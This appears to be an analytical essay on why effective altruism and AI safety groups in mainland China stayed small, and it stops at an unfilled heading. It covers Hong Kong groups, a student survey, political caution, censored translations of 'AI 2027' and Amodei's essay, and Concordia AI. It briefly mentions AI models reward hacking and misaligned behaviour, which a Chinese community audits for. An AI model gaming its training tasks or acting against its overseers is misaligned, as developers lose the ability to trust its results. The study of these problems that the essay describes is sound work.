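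Universities seem to object much less to AI safety as a subject than to student clubs devoted to it. NYU Shanghai's *AI Series*, a short online course, opens with the question of how critical AI safety is to humanity. The Party journal *Qiushi* has since published a warning of a threat to human survival. jacquesthibs cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

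The United Arab Emirates is also an authoritarian state and bans political parties, but NYU's Abu Dhabi campus had an Effective Altruism Student Interest Group that used the movement's name openly, so authoritarian government alone doesn't prevent such a group. The Gazelle's *Effective Altruists at NYUAD Bond and Do Good at Retreat* (2021) describes a fully funded two-day retreat at a Dubai hotel that the group held for students from its Arete Fellowship. China's rules on student societies and their outside ties are a better explanation, although the Abu Dhabi and Shanghai campuses also differ in their students and budgets. NYU in New York had a fellowship too and, by the Shanghai founder's account, an open policy on clubs, but there is little public detail about how that group developed.

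### Hong Kong

Effective altruism has had an openly named group in Hong Kong since 2015. According to Effective Altruism Hong Kong, Brian Tse, who later co-wrote the 80,000 Hours guide on China, discovered the movement during an exchange at Harvard and gathered six friends to start a group at home. The next year they ran Asia's first EAGx, a locally organised effective altruism conference. The group now offers talks, careers events, fundraisers and an eight-week course called the Horizon Fellowship.

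The city's AI safety group, AI Safety Hong Kong, is much newer and announced its launch in April 2026 (AI Safety Hong Kong, 2026). It invited people of all backgrounds to its first reading group on 14 May, on an essay by Dario Amodei. The group held its second meeting at a law firm in the business district and advertised it to people in law, business and policy as well as research. Participants read an article on evidence that current models already behave in misaligned ways.

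The group reports in a funding application on Manifund that 20 to 25 people attend each monthly meeting and that more than 40 register for 25 to 30 places. Its largest webinars draw 200 or more registrations. It has sent comments to the Hong Kong government on a five-year plan and is helping to launch an AI safety group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

The comparison is uneven, which weakens the evidence that the mainland's rules are to blame. Hong Kong is a rich, international city where many people work in English, and the reading group seeks out professionals as much as students. EA Hong Kong's members used to be mostly university students, few of them local, although working people and locals had become more common by 2022. The group's survival is therefore weak evidence of how effective altruism appeals to Chinese speakers. Its members do include people from the mainland, so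 some mainlanders will join an openly named group once they live near one.

The Hong Kong figures also suggest that a mainland city might have only a few dozen members even without political restrictions. After months of open advertising in a city of more than seven million people, the Hong Kong reading group attracts just about enough people to found one student society on the mainland.

### Organisers who chose to stay small

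Deliberate caution is the best-documented explanation because organisers and advisers described it in their own words. They also passed up chances to grow. The founder in Shanghai discouraged fellows who wanted to take over, Todd told translators to wait, and the Tianxia Forum turns away newcomers. Nobody knows how many people would have joined if the organisers and advisers had chosen differently.

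Caution is also hard to separate from restriction, since the organisers were cautious mostly because of what officials might do. The best way to tell them apart is to see what happens to people who are less careful. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that they created one of the largest AI safety communities in China and that employees of AI companies often take its courses. They give no membership figure, and "one of the largest" is a modest claim when there are few such communities. But the community has a public website, and its organisers publish their contact details and report good relations with several companies.

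By late 2026, AI safety organisers outside the universities could be fairly open, but their experience is a poor guide to how a university would have treated an effective altruism club in 2019.

### The survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students

Perhaps few students were interested in the first place. The best evidence comes from Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, who questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited respondents through Treehole (树洞), an online platform that each university reserves for its current students. They paid each respondent a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan through WeChat, and used the WeChat accounts to help prevent repeat answers. To exclude outsiders, they checked IP addresses and asked a question about the respondent's university. About 60 per cent of respondents were men, which matched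 the researchers' estimate for the two universities, so they did not weight the results.

Seven of the nine questions asked for agreement or a level of concern. The answers, rounded to whole percentages, were:

| Statement or question | Agree or yes | Disagree or no | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35 | 43 | 21 |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 7 | 12 |
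| Worried about AI's effects on one's own life | 31 | 49 | 20 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 | 6 | 9 |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26 | 61 | 14 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 | 64 | 19 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 33 | 18 |

In the other two questions, students ranked risks. They ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Among risks from AI itself, 27 per cent put surveillance or loss of privacy first. Existential risk received the second most first-place votes, and the welfare of AI systems received the fewest.

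The Chinese students were less alarmed than Americans on most questions. Corvino and Li cite polls from about a year earlier in which between 51 and 61 per cent of American adults supported a pause. In one of those polls, 44 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could cause human extinction. But Americans also ranked AI last among the likely causes of extinction, and 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their own lives, compared with 49 per cent of the Chinese students. American students have still founded many AI safety groups.

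Disbelief in the danger could explain the shortage of groups only if it were almost universal. The 17 per cent who thought AI could threaten humanity amount to about 178 of the respondents. Founding a registered society takes twenty students, or one in 2,000 at a university with 40,000. Enough students took the risk seriously to fill a reading group, but it is unclear how many would have turned up. Ticking a box for a few yuan takes much less commitment than eight weeks of reading, and the survey had no question about joining a group or changing career plans.

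Other limits make the percentages less precise than they look. Students chose whether to take part, so those interested in AI may be overrepresented, and students at two elite universities in Beijing don't represent the whole country. Respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that some may have given the answers they thought acceptable, and that the questions on regulation and cooperation with the United States had political implications. The cooperation question is also ambiguous, because students who think nobody will develop AI safely would disagree with the statement too. The researchers translated "transformative AI" as "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), a more familiar phrase that may sound less dramatic.

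One of the researchers, Boshen Li of the Jamestown Foundation, lists an internship at Concordia AI, an organization in the field. If this connection had biased the survey, it would probably have found more alarm than it did.

### Cultural misfit

Students might accept that AI is dangerous and still dislike the movements that talk about it. If so, Chinese readers would reject the material even in a good translation, or accept AI safety but reject effective altruism. They don't reject all of it. AI Frontiers reports that AI Era, an influential WeChat account, published an earnest summary of Amodei's essay on the risks of AI the day after the essay appeared.

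The evidence on effective altruism is much weaker. Lao Mein blames the idea of altruism itself. alkjash adds nationalism, and traces it to a sense of insecurity left by the "century of humiliation", when foreign powers defeated China and occupied parts of it. Nationalism could make a movement from Oxford unwelcome whatever it taught. Both writers rely on personal impressions, and Corvino and Li did not ask about charity or effective altruism. Cultural misfit may explain a good deal about why effective altruism groups stayed small, though it explains little about AI safety groups.

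### Money and go-betweens

A discussion group costs almost nothing, so a lack of money seems to have mainly affected projects that needed paid staff. The Shanghai founder didn't blame money for the end of the fellowship, while the organisers on Manifund, who spent their donations on salary, closed their appeal far short of its goal.

Paid work is scarce for researchers too. Corvino, who co-wrote the student survey, argued in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few established full-time jobs. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which discusses the essay, notes that the available figures do not show how much independent groups receive.

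China has plenty of charitable money. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the research organisation Yishan Data estimate that people and companies donated 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) to social organisations and the Red Cross in 2023. More than three-quarters came from companies, and 14.6 billion yuan went to scientific research. But Corvino argues that the funding structure and non-profit rules favour work inside established institutions. A foreign non-profit without a registered office in China must send money for a temporary project through a Chinese partner's bank account, and an informal student group cannot be that partner.

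The community could also earn money by selling services to companies. CMLKevin and Sun want to place staff inside AI companies to find faulty training tasks that let a model earn a high score without doing the work properly. They estimate that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. If companies paid for this, the community would depend less on philanthropy, but its organisers are still asking for donations and investment.

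Lao Mein thought the scarcest resource was people who could deal with both Western donors and Chinese engineers. Such people do seem to help. The Hong Kong group, for example, began because Tse had encountered the movement at Harvard. But foreign contacts counted against the proposed group in Shanghai, so a go-between who is very useful to an organisation seeking donors may make it harder for a club to register.

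### When organisers graduate

Student groups often struggle when their leaders graduate, with or without political restrictions. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often effective altruism or AI safety groups lapse at that point, so there is no way to tell whether Chinese groups fail unusually often.

There are signs that trouble with leadership handovers is common. The EA Forum's *University groups* index lists a June 2024 post on what groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession, and a November 2024 post on ten mistakes an organiser made when handing over a group. Antonio Azevedo wrote the June post, and an organiser of the same name in Abu Dhabi was due to graduate that year. If they are the same person, handovers were a concern even at the campus where the group operated openly.

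Turnover alone could explain many closures. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five handovers succeed. A group that changes leaders once a year then has a 41 per cent chance of surviving four years (0.8⁴). If organisers leave twice as often, as they might at a university where students spend semesters abroad, the chance falls to 17 per cent (0.8⁸).

Turnover may explain why the Arete Fellowship paused when its founder left, but it can't explain why no new groups replaced the ones that closed. Students abroad can restart a group the next autumn with a grant or a training programme. In China, a new founder would face the same registration rules as earlier founders, and experienced organisers might advise against trying.

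### Competition from university laboratories

A student who can join a professor's research group has less reason to start a club, but the timing is wrong for this to be the main reason the earlier groups stayed small. If it were, student groups should have been common before the laboratories grew and rarer afterwards. The Arete Fellowship ended in 2023, when Chinese researchers were publishing only a couple of papers a month on the safety of advanced AI.

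The explanation is more plausible for the years since. EconoTimes reports that Concordia AI's 2026 survey of the field identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Concordia's report two years earlier had identified 11. The China AI Safety and Development Association has its official address at Tsinghua, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and many of its leading staff are affiliated with the university. A computer science student at Tsinghua can now meet important people in the field without founding a group.

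Clubs and laboratories coexist elsewhere, however. The forum's index includes posts about student AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, all of which have very strong AI research. The University of Hong Kong is developing a centre for research and networking (*Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub*) while AI Safety Hong Kong expands. Laboratories also don't replace courses on choosing a career or a charity, so they can't explain the shortage of effective altruism groups.

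### Groups that leave no record

All these comparisons rely on groups that someone has written about publicly. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), a magazine feature, opens in a living room outside Hangzhou where ten people in their twenties had gathered to learn to build software with AI. Such gatherings have grown common over the past three years, according to the feature. This one began with a lesson on getting around OpenAI's block on users in China, which would be a good reason not to advertise it. It had nothing to do with AI safety, but a private reading group on AI risk could look the same from outside, and neither would leave much trace unless a journalist visited.

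The total number of groups can't be estimated by comparing two lists, a method sometimes used for hidden populations, because the available lists aren't independent. If they were, and one had *a* names, the other had *b*, and *c* names appeared on both, the total would be roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. But forum posts and fundraising pages both come from organisers who write in English and want contacts abroad, so the same groups tend to appear on both, and the estimate would be too low. If five groups are known, they could be half of the total or a twentieth of it.

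The missing groups probably also differ from the known ones. Organisers often write in English when they need money or partners, or after a project has ended, so the record is likely to exaggerate foreign ties, shortages of money and failure. A circle of Chinese friends who have met quietly for five years would be evidence against several of the explanations above, but outsiders would not know about it. The missing groups may not be small either, since a community can grow large on Chinese platforms before anyone describes it in English.

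### Which explanation fits which group

The evidence suggests that the club rules and turnover together kept effective altruism groups on campus small, and that caution made both problems worse. All three contributed to the end of the Shanghai fellowship, which might have survived any one of them alone. This conclusion relies heavily on that single case, though, and evidence about private groups on other campuses could overturn it.

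The proposals for a national group and for high-school clubs probably failed because of caution and a shortage of organisers. Neither is known to have reached an official who could refuse it. Other effective altruists discouraged both proposals, and the national group lacked a co-organiser.

Lack of money is the main limit on the anonymous community. It also matters for independent AI safety work, where people have little reason to stay because jobs are scarce. Lack of interest is a poor explanation for why AI safety as a whole stayed small, and the field may no longer be small if CMLKevin and Sun are right about their community.

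Cultural misfit may still be a reason effective altruism stayed small in China, and Hong Kong would be a good place to test this. A course taught there in Chinese to mainland students would reach people with a similar background, but without the mainland's rules on clubs. If few of them signed up, those rules would be a less convincing explanation.

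## How groups handle political sensitivity, and what it costs

There is no public report of Chinese authorities punishing anyone for belonging to an effective altruism or AI safety group, but organisers still plan for the possibility. Their precautions include making groups look less foreign, hiding who is in them, and keeping texts and meetings away from subjects that interest censors or the police.

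### What each precaution protects against

A neutral name protects a group from a bad first impression. An administrator who searches for "effective altruism" finds a movement that took shape in Oxford, while a search for "Arete" turns up an ancient Greek word. Chinese vocabulary also helps, because *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and officials already say that AI should be *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "safe and controllable".

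A group's name does little to protect it once an official asks who trains its organisers or pays for its events. Having few foreign ties is then the best protection. The anonymous organisation on Manifund, for example, has mostly Chinese donors.

Foreign money for AI causes has also had bad publicity. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retells a Wired investigation of Build American AI, a non-profit that spread favourable messages about AI and fears about China. Wired linked the group to a political fund whose donors included a co-founder of OpenAI. The group has no connection to student clubs, but an official who reads such stories may not distinguish carefully between American AI donors.

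Anonymity protects individuals, including from employers and hostile strangers online. According to Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz protected the people he met in China by identifying only those behind published work and public speeches. Personal invitation limits how many people know about a meeting and lets the organiser decide whom to trust. The Tianxia Forum's entry form is a weaker filter because it checks whether applicants know the ideas, not whether they are discreet.

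Keeping to technical subjects protects a group from looking like a critic of the government. A seminar on why image classifiers fail is unlikely to get a group in trouble, but one on how the police use them might. Lawfare describes a man who dressed as a surveillance camera for Halloween in Shanghai in 2023. Witnesses saw police questioning him, and the public never learned what happened to him.

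Leaving out passages about the Chinese state protects a text from deletion and its publisher from losing an account. Censorship also affects private messages. The Carnegie Endowment reports that a WeChat user joked to a colleague about a remark by Xi Jinping on immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. A reading group that organises on WeChat has to expect that its messages can be blocked in the same way.

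### How Chinese outlets edited "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay

Edited translations are the best-documented of these precautions, because anyone can compare the Chinese version with the original. Two texts attracted the most coverage. In the scenario "AI 2027", competition between the United States and China leads both to cut corners on safety. Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, describes the Chinese Communist Party as one of several dangers of powerful AI. AI Frontiers found more than twenty Chinese articles on each and estimates a readership of over a million.

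AI Era published an article on "AI 2027" less than a day after the scenario came out, first on WeChat, then on the financial site Sina Finance and on The Paper, a state media outlet. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), which examines nine Chinese pieces on the scenario from the first few days, translates the article's timeline in full. In the timeline, AI catches up with human researchers in June 2027, and by December people have only a few months left to control their own future. The timeline does not mention China. The article does mention that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70 per cent. The editors evidently thought they could publish predictions of human extinction but not of a race with China.

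The edits to Amodei's essay varied more. A recruitment firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". One summary discussed the use of AI to seize power without mentioning the Chinese government, which Amodei had named. Wall Street News cut only the paragraph that singled out the Party and kept the general argument about how authoritarian governments could misuse AI.

AI Frontiers studied 61 Chinese articles about four Western essays in which US-China competition is central. Only 43 per cent of the articles mentioned that competition, most of them briefly. The share was 60 per cent for articles on "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for those on Amodei's essay. The articles were otherwise fair to their subjects. About 85 per cent took no position on the essay they covered, and AI Era described Amodei as "gentle and elegant".

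The cuts did more damage to "AI 2027" than to the Wall Street News translation of Amodei, which kept his argument about authoritarian governments, so readers could still apply it to their own government. The characters in "AI 2027" ignore warning signs because they fear the other country will win. The edited timeline omits this motive, so people who read only that version learn when AI becomes dangerous but not why nobody stops.

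Writers and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves. The originals were freely accessible in mainland China, which would be odd if the authorities had ordered the media to suppress their contents. An order would also tend to produce the same omissions everywhere, but they varied widely. One blogger covered the theft of an American AI model by Chinese spies but called China "East Big" (东大). Another kept even the references to Taiwan and presented the scenario as science fiction. In a Zhihu thread with more than 155,000 views, users openly discussed American chip controls and what many saw as the scenario's bias against China.

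However, this evidence can't rule out instructions to particular outlets. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* considers self-censorship likely but calls the level at which it happens "murky", because the author, an editor, the publisher or an official could have removed references to China from the AI Era article. The three platforms carried the same text, so they are evidence of only one decision. Several other writers repeated the article's mistake of giving the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, and may have copied its omissions too.

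Self-censorship also depends on what people expect the state to do. In the post that Zhang translates, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek begins to describe how AI might bring about communism, then breaks off with "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". He was worried even though he was praising communism, the Party's official goal.

Some omissions may have had nothing to do with fear. AI Frontiers suggests that editors expected their readers to care more about new technology than about geopolitics. Someone also uploaded 46 minutes of a three-hour interview about "AI 2027" to the video site Bilibili, without the part on the race with China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* takes this as a sign of editorial preference. But the excerpt consists of the interview's first four sections in order, and it also omits a later discussion of whether AI could transform science,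 so the uploader may just have stopped adding subtitles partway through.

### What caution gains and loses

The strongest argument for caution is that Chinese members bear most of the risk and, unlike foreign organisers, can't leave the consequences behind. Organisers also can't undo publicity. They can publish a member's name later, with the member's consent, but they can't make people forget a name that has already circulated.

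Caution can also keep work going. An outlet that insisted on translating Amodei's paragraph about the Party might not have published the essay at all, leaving its readers without the rest. The Chinese articles on "AI 2027" often linked to the original, so readers with good English could find what was missing. The only complete Chinese translation that *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* found, which was attributed to Google's Gemini 2.5 model, had 105 views. This suggests that an uncut text on an obscure page is a poor substitute for a cut version in a large outlet, though it doesn't show that the cuts attracted readers, because a large outlet has a large audience whatever it prints.

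The drawbacks for recruitment and fundraising are easier to observe. The student who proposed a national group in 2023 did not know about the Arete Fellowship in the same city, and the anonymous organisation could not publicly give a full answer to a reader's question about corruption.

Political caution may make handovers harder, though this is mostly inference. A new leader needs to know who the members are, which professor was helpful and what went wrong last year, but a careful founder avoids writing these things down. If the contacts exist only in the founder's memory and private messages, the group may have to start again when the founder graduates. Two people could keep the contacts, but the founder would have to trust a second person early, and groups of this size often have only one organiser.

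Keeping to technical subjects also prevents groups from discussing questions that interest students. Students in Corvino and Li's survey most often put surveillance or loss of privacy first among AI risks, and state surveillance is one of the hardest subjects for a Chinese group to discuss openly. Discussing what data shopping apps collect would be safer, and the survey did not establish which kind of surveillance the students had in mind. Either way, a course that covers only technical alignment leaves out the problem that many potential members worry about most. It also prepares them poorly for governance work, which involves asking who controls an AI system and who can stop those in control from abusing it.

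The groups' low profile also has consequences abroad. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks treats the absence of "doomer" groups in China as a sign that the American campaign to slow AI is manufactured. This is a poor inference, because China has few independent campaign groups on any politically sensitive subject, and many of its scientists have publicly warned about losing control of AI. Still, the groups cannot help correct Sacks while they stay out of public view.

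Secrecy could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. If officials discovered that a club with a neutral name was receiving undisclosed money from abroad, the secrecy might worry them more than the money. No public case tests this, but the possibility is a good reason to distinguish between leaving a foreign connection out of the advertising and lying about it. Participants also deserve to know where a course comes from before they invite friends or list it on an application.

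Of these precautions, protecting members' names seems clearly worthwhile, but hiding the group's existence is much harder to justify. A group can protect names without hiding its existence. The anonymous organisation, for example, holds events but keeps its organisers' names off its fundraising page. It is not a student club, though, so a university might not tolerate the same openness.

### How attitudes changed in 2026

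During 2026 it became easier to discuss the dangers of advanced AI in official Chinese terms, while American warnings about the same dangers drew more suspicion.

In January, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July gave the subject much more authority. In passages Labenz quotes, Xi considered how people should live alongside thinking machines and called for legal, monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems to "keep AI under human control". Labenz, whose episode on the subject was sponsored by Anthropic, thinks Xi sounds more worried about AI in the speech than most prominent American politicians do. A Xinhua commentary on 18 July listed risk awareness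 and keeping AI safe and controllable among the speech's four main points.

The Party journal *Qiushi* went further in November, warning of a threat to human survival. Students who quote it may be misunderstood, since jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take its term for an "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst". A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November called for AI to remain under human control at all times and recommended starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Student organisers who keep to technical topics have reached a similar conclusion on a much smaller scale.

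Official concern about "control" can also mean the Party's control over society. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (The News International, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. Labenz considers it incomplete, though not wrong, to read "loss of control" as meaning loss of social control. That seems right, since "a threat to human survival" would be an odd description of social unrest.

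Chinese media openly reported American warnings the same month, though the warnings got a mixed reception. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report, carried by Guangming Online, on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Straits Times reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that such warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

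But when Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Later that month the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, though neither agreed to slow down. Beijing therefore seems to object less to the idea that AI is dangerous than to American companies deciding how to respond.

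Ordinary scepticism may have other causes, such as the belief that Beijing could simply pull the plug, which appears in Lily Kuo's September report for The New York Times. People who believe this can distrust the warnings without thinking that Americans are plotting against them.

Zhang found real anger among Chinese technologists. Liu's post compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Comments on the post and on two popular platforms were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". The post stayed online, and even state-owned media covered it sympathetically. Zhang thinks many Chinese observers underestimate how sincere American beliefs about AI are, and look for a coordinated plan against China instead. Zhang traces that sincerity partly to effective altruism.

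AI Frontiers mainly counted articles, in which Amodei was "gentle and elegant", while the comments Zhang read in September came from people reacting to a provocative post. These samples are too different to show that opinion changed in between. Commenters on Zhihu had already complained about anti-Chinese bias in "AI 2027" in April 2025.

Edited translations may have contributed to the anger, although neither source makes this connection. Someone who knew Amodei only from the milder Chinese summaries would not have learned how strongly he opposes the Party. During the summer, Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance with years of experience around AI that Amodei supports restrictions on chip exports to China because he wants democracies to stay ahead. The acquaintance was baffled and could hardly believe that this was the whole explanation. The cuts may have spared editors trouble, but they may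 also have left readers to learn Amodei's views later from people who were angry about them.

### What a student group could expect now

No public source reports a university approving or refusing a club because of anything officials said in 2026, so the effects on student groups can only be inferred. Students can probably now propose a reading group on keeping AI under human control more easily. They can cite the president and *Qiushi* in the application, and a nervous adviser can point to the same sources if anyone complains. The students would not need to translate "existential risk" or explain what LessWrong is.

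Running a group that looks American has probably become harder. People who read Zhang's account may now connect effective altruism with export controls. A course built around essays from Anthropic could put off the engineers its organizers most want to attract. A group that campaigned for an international pause would be supporting an idea the foreign ministry has publicly rejected.

The effect of official attention is less certain. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, one contributor wondered whether it would lead to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research would give students more supervisors and jobs. But if the Ministry of State Security treats AI as a threat to Party rule, a seminar on who should control advanced AI is more likely to draw police attention than one on interpretability.

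A group that teaches Amodei's essay would also have to decide whether to include his passage on the Party. If the organiser leaves it out, members may find it later and wonder what else is missing. Including it means discussing in a Chinese classroom whether the Party should have powerful AI. The safest course is probably to assign Chinese scientists' writing on loss of control instead and let members find Amodei's essay themselves, but then nobody helps them judge his argument.

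## Where members went afterwards

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks everyone who joined these groups in a given year and records what they were doing some years later. The evidence consists of a few public biographies, some programme reports and organisers' recollections. This is enough to trace a handful of careers, but not to establish what members usually went on to do.

### How the sources mislead

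People tailor their biographies to the occasion and leave out what doesn't fit. Effective Altruism Hong Kong names Brian Tse, who also founded Concordia AI, as its founder, but two of his biographies don't mention effective altruism. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI, mentions that he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, lists his studies at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. If a less prominent person's biography omits the movement, that is therefore weak evidence that they had no connection to it.

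Most of the biographies that outsiders can find are in English, on the websites of institutes and conferences with an international audience. Someone who joined Alibaba's advertising team has little reason to publish one, and people who lose interest in AI risk seldom announce it. Members who stayed in the field or went abroad are therefore easier to find than those who left it or took jobs in China.

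Programme reports have a similar bias. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, follows one graduate through work with the United Nations and the US government to a research post at GovAI and then a job in AI governance at Microsoft. But ERA chose to feature alumni who work on the risks of advanced AI, so the page doesn't show how many of its other alumni do. Even a selective page like this would be an improvement for China, but there seems to be no public one for the Tianxia Fellowship, Concordia's lectures or any of the Chinese-language courses, perhaps because cautious organisers avoid publishing names.

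Organisers know about people who have no public profile, but they hear mostly from those who keep in touch. They also tend to ask soon after a course, when enthusiasm is highest. The founder at NYU Shanghai knew of one participant who was strongly considering a career in AI safety, but there is no later report of what that person did. gpcn gave no figure for the growth in China-related careers since 2018.

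### How Concordia AI grew

Concordia AI is the best-documented destination of a member of an earlier group. It began as Concordia Consulting, a small field-building consultancy. Its early work, such as organising the 2022 lectures on alignment, mostly brought Western ideas to China. According to GovAI, Tse wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and advised several authors who write about AI on publishing in China.

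Concordia later also began explaining AI safety in China to people abroad. It published its first report on the subject shortly before the 2023 British AI safety summit, and Tse shared it with other attendees. The reports cover the whole country but are not government assessments, since Concordia is a social enterprise (a business with a social purpose).

In 2025 Concordia also started to assess AI models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents the first results from its monitoring platform, which covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia built the platform because developers assess their own models without a common standard or independent verification, and occasional outside tests can't show whether risks are rising.

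Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. Its report for the first quarter of that year had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what it considered a key threshold. Concordia also published four newsletter briefings between 10 September and 29 October, on subjects including US-China talks and China's new export controls on AI.

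In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, spoke at an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a Politico report on the trip. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

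Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said they had discussed Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow development of increasingly powerful systems. Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

The visit is good evidence that Concordia has access to OpenAI. OpenAI did not have to let a Beijing organisation brief its staff, and US-China relations were poor enough that Washington was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The visit is much weaker evidence that Concordia influenced OpenAI, because the public account of the discussions comes from Tse and Ng, and nobody has reported that OpenAI did anything differently afterwards. A coordinated slowdown is also a delicate subject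 in China, where the foreign ministry has dismissed the idea. Concordia therefore probably has to explain Chinese views of a slowdown without appearing to campaign for one.

### Which staff came from earlier groups

Tse founded Effective Altruism Hong Kong and co-wrote the 80,000 Hours guide for China specialists. In its early work, Concordia relied on contact with experts, which fits the guide's advice.

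Ng's route is also well documented, but it does not include a student group. The Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng* lists a master's degree from Peking University, which she took as a Yenching Scholar on an international programme. She was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which did much of the early academic work on existential risk. She then worked for Professor Wang Jisi at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies before joining Concordia.

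Kwan Yee Ng has managed Concordia's work with the United Nations, the international AI summits and "Track II" dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from different countries), according to Oxford AIGI's page *Kwan Yee Ng*. She was also a writer for an early edition of the international scientific report on AI safety, which 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists her in its credits.

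Her years in Oxford put her close to effective altruism, but none of this shows that she belonged to one of its groups. Boshen Li, one of the two researchers behind the student survey, links Concordia to a policy institute in Washington through his internship, but not to a campus group.

Tse discovered effective altruism at Harvard before he founded the Hong Kong group, so the group did not introduce him to the subject. It may have given him experience and contacts, but his career is weak evidence of what a local group does for someone who simply joins. No public biography appears to describe an ordinary member of a mainland campus group going on to a job in AI safety.

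### Other routes

There is a second example in Hong Kong. Kenneth Chan, the managing director of Effective Altruism Hong Kong, gathered the team that started AI Safety Hong Kong in 2026. Two AI safety organisations now have founders who also led the same small effective altruism group. This is the best evidence that a local group can help create lasting institutions, though it took about a decade, both people were leaders of the group, and the group could use its own name in Hong Kong.

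Careers are much easier to follow where student groups are public. AI Safety Hong Kong's appeal on Manifund describes the career of its adviser, Tzu Kit Chan. He ran Stanford's AI alignment group and co-founded the one at Caltech, then worked in operations at MATS, a research training programme. He is now chief of staff at Atlas Computing and has advised more than 45 university and national groups. Someone who ran an unnamed reading group on the mainland, in Beijing for example, may have had a similar career but could not describe it so openly.

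Members who stayed in China and kept working on safety have probably gone mostly to universities and large laboratories, because that is where the work is. Most of the key research groups in Concordia's 2026 survey were at universities, and EconoTimes reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about a tenth of the papers. Doctoral programmes abroad must also be a common destination for graduates of Sino-foreign universities. Doctoral students' web pages, in China and abroad, usually list a supervisor and publications but not the discussion group that first made the student curious. The founder of the Arete Fellowship moved to New York, but nobody has published a list of where its participants went.

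No members are documented as having joined Chinese AI companies. The only documented link is that the companies' staff have taken courses run by an AI safety community. The community's organisers, CMLKevin and Sun, describe why a former member might find it hard to work on safety at such a company. They say managers want senior researchers to make models more capable, and companies widely regard slower development as too costly. A former member who joins could be the company's best internal advocate for safety or could spend every day making models more capable, and it isn't possible to tell which from a job title.

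Unrelated careers are the least documented route and may well be the most common. Some are hard to classify. One Arete participant reported a new focus on testing recommendation algorithms for bias, which many computer scientists would call AI safety but which has little to do with loss of control. If another went into banking and gave a tenth of their salary to effective charities, an effective altruist would consider that a success, but someone trying to build the field of AI safety would consider it a loss.

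### Does leaving count as failure?

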